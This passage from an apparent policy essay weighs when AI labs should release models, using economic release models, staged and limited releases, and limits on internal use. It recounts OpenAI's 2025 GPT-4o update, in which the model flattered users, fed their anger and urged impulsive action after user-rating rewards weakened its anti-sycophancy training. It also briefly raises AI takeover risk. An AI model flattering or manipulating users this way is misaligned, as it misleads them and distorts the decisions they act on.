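If the lab can withdraw the model after release, releasing now is worth −1 in the first period and 9 in the second, when the lab keeps the model in release only if it is safe. The total is 8. Waiting is slightly better, at 9, if time alone reveals a hazard. But if only release reveals it, a lab that waits learns nothing and never releases, so waiting is worth 0.

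If a lab can learn more only by releasing a model, and can withdraw it afterwards, the lab should accept more risk than it otherwise would. In this example, release is worthwhile up to a risk of about 17 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if the lab would learn nothing from it.

Gans finds that a partial release may be best if the lab cannot withdraw the model. Here, releasing to 45 per cent of users first, and to the rest only if no harm appears, is worth about 1. A lab cannot publish weights to only some of the public, but OpenAI tried something similar with GPT-2 by publishing the smaller versions first.

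### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

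OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, these ratings weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The fault did not show up in the small trial OpenAI ran. The users who took part seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched.

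A larger trial of the same kind would probably have produced the same result. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a trial with even one user in a thousand would have included half a million people. But the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch checks did not include a test for it.

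General release therefore revealed in about two days a problem that weeks more of the planned testing would have missed. But the company already knew about the risk, and a few days spent writing a test for it might have revealed the problem too, without exposing the public. Restoring the old version also could not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

### What a limited release can replace

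A limited release can work well if the lab looks for the right things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a small, monitored group of staff found unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added safeguards and then restored limited access. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans, whose model favours early adoption, also recommends small experiments while the damage can still be limited.

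Guerreiro and colleagues include the size of a trial in their model. If κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something, a smaller trial with n users succeeds with probability

(n/κ)^α

where α is between 0 and 1, and a lower α means that small trials are more informative. A trial with 1 per cent of the necessary users has a 10 per cent chance of success if α is 0.5 and a 63 per cent chance if it is 0.1. Nobody has measured α for a frontier model, and it probably varies with the fault. Twenty partners might soon notice that a model ignores instructions, but they would never see how it affects an election.

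Some effects appear only with both wide use and time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from use with learning over time. They propose that a regulator cap how fast a company can scale up a technology and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this gives the best worst-case result when the regulator does not know what the company knows or exactly how its interests differ from society's. For a hosted model, a regulator could cap the number of users and raise the cap every few weeks.

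*Beware delaying public deployment* claims that a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one. This claim is more convincing about public awareness and the spread of power than about finding faults. A lab can learn a great deal about a model's faults from a few thousand well-chosen users, but everyone else still lacks access to the model.

Learning about a harm by releasing a model also means suffering that harm at least once. In the two-period example, a lab that can withdraw its model should not release it if the possible loss is more than 180, because what it learns is no longer worth the risk. A lab should not release a model to the public to find out whether it can help cause a pandemic.

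### Slowing internal use as well

Much of the essay's objection no longer applies if a lab restricts its own use of a model during a hold. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) recommends several layers of protection around internal deployment, so that one can catch what another misses. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in research is a small step in the same direction.

*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) goes further, proposing that no lab be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Brinton likewise wants labs to use only publicly released models in their research. Either rule would narrow the gap, but it would also give labs a strong new reason to release a model before it was ready, because their research would depend on the launch. Either rule would also have to specify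 whether a heavily filtered version counts as the same model.

Some models may be unfit for both internal use and public release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who say the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. If they are right, releasing those models sooner would be a poor remedy, and there is a stronger case for limiting their use inside the labs.

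### Facts and values

Better evidence could settle part of this dispute. Labs could compare how many faults they find in a limited release with how many more appear after a general one, and measure how much a model held back from release speeds up work on its successor. Evidence could also show whether governments act sooner when the public has the newest models, and whether a misaligned model would pass on its goals, though the second question is much harder to test safely.

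Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the answers to the factual questions. One person might accept more cyberattacks this year to reduce the chance of an AI takeover later, while another might think a lab has no right to make that choice for the hospital patients the attacks could harm. People also disagree about how much a lab may learn from users who have not agreed to a trial. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance, and afterwards it planned an opt-in testing phase.

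The answer also depends on whose interests count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers the timing of superintelligence from the perspective of people who already exist, and compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. On that view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, the pattern that *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would accept far less risk, because a catastrophe could prevent those generations from existing.
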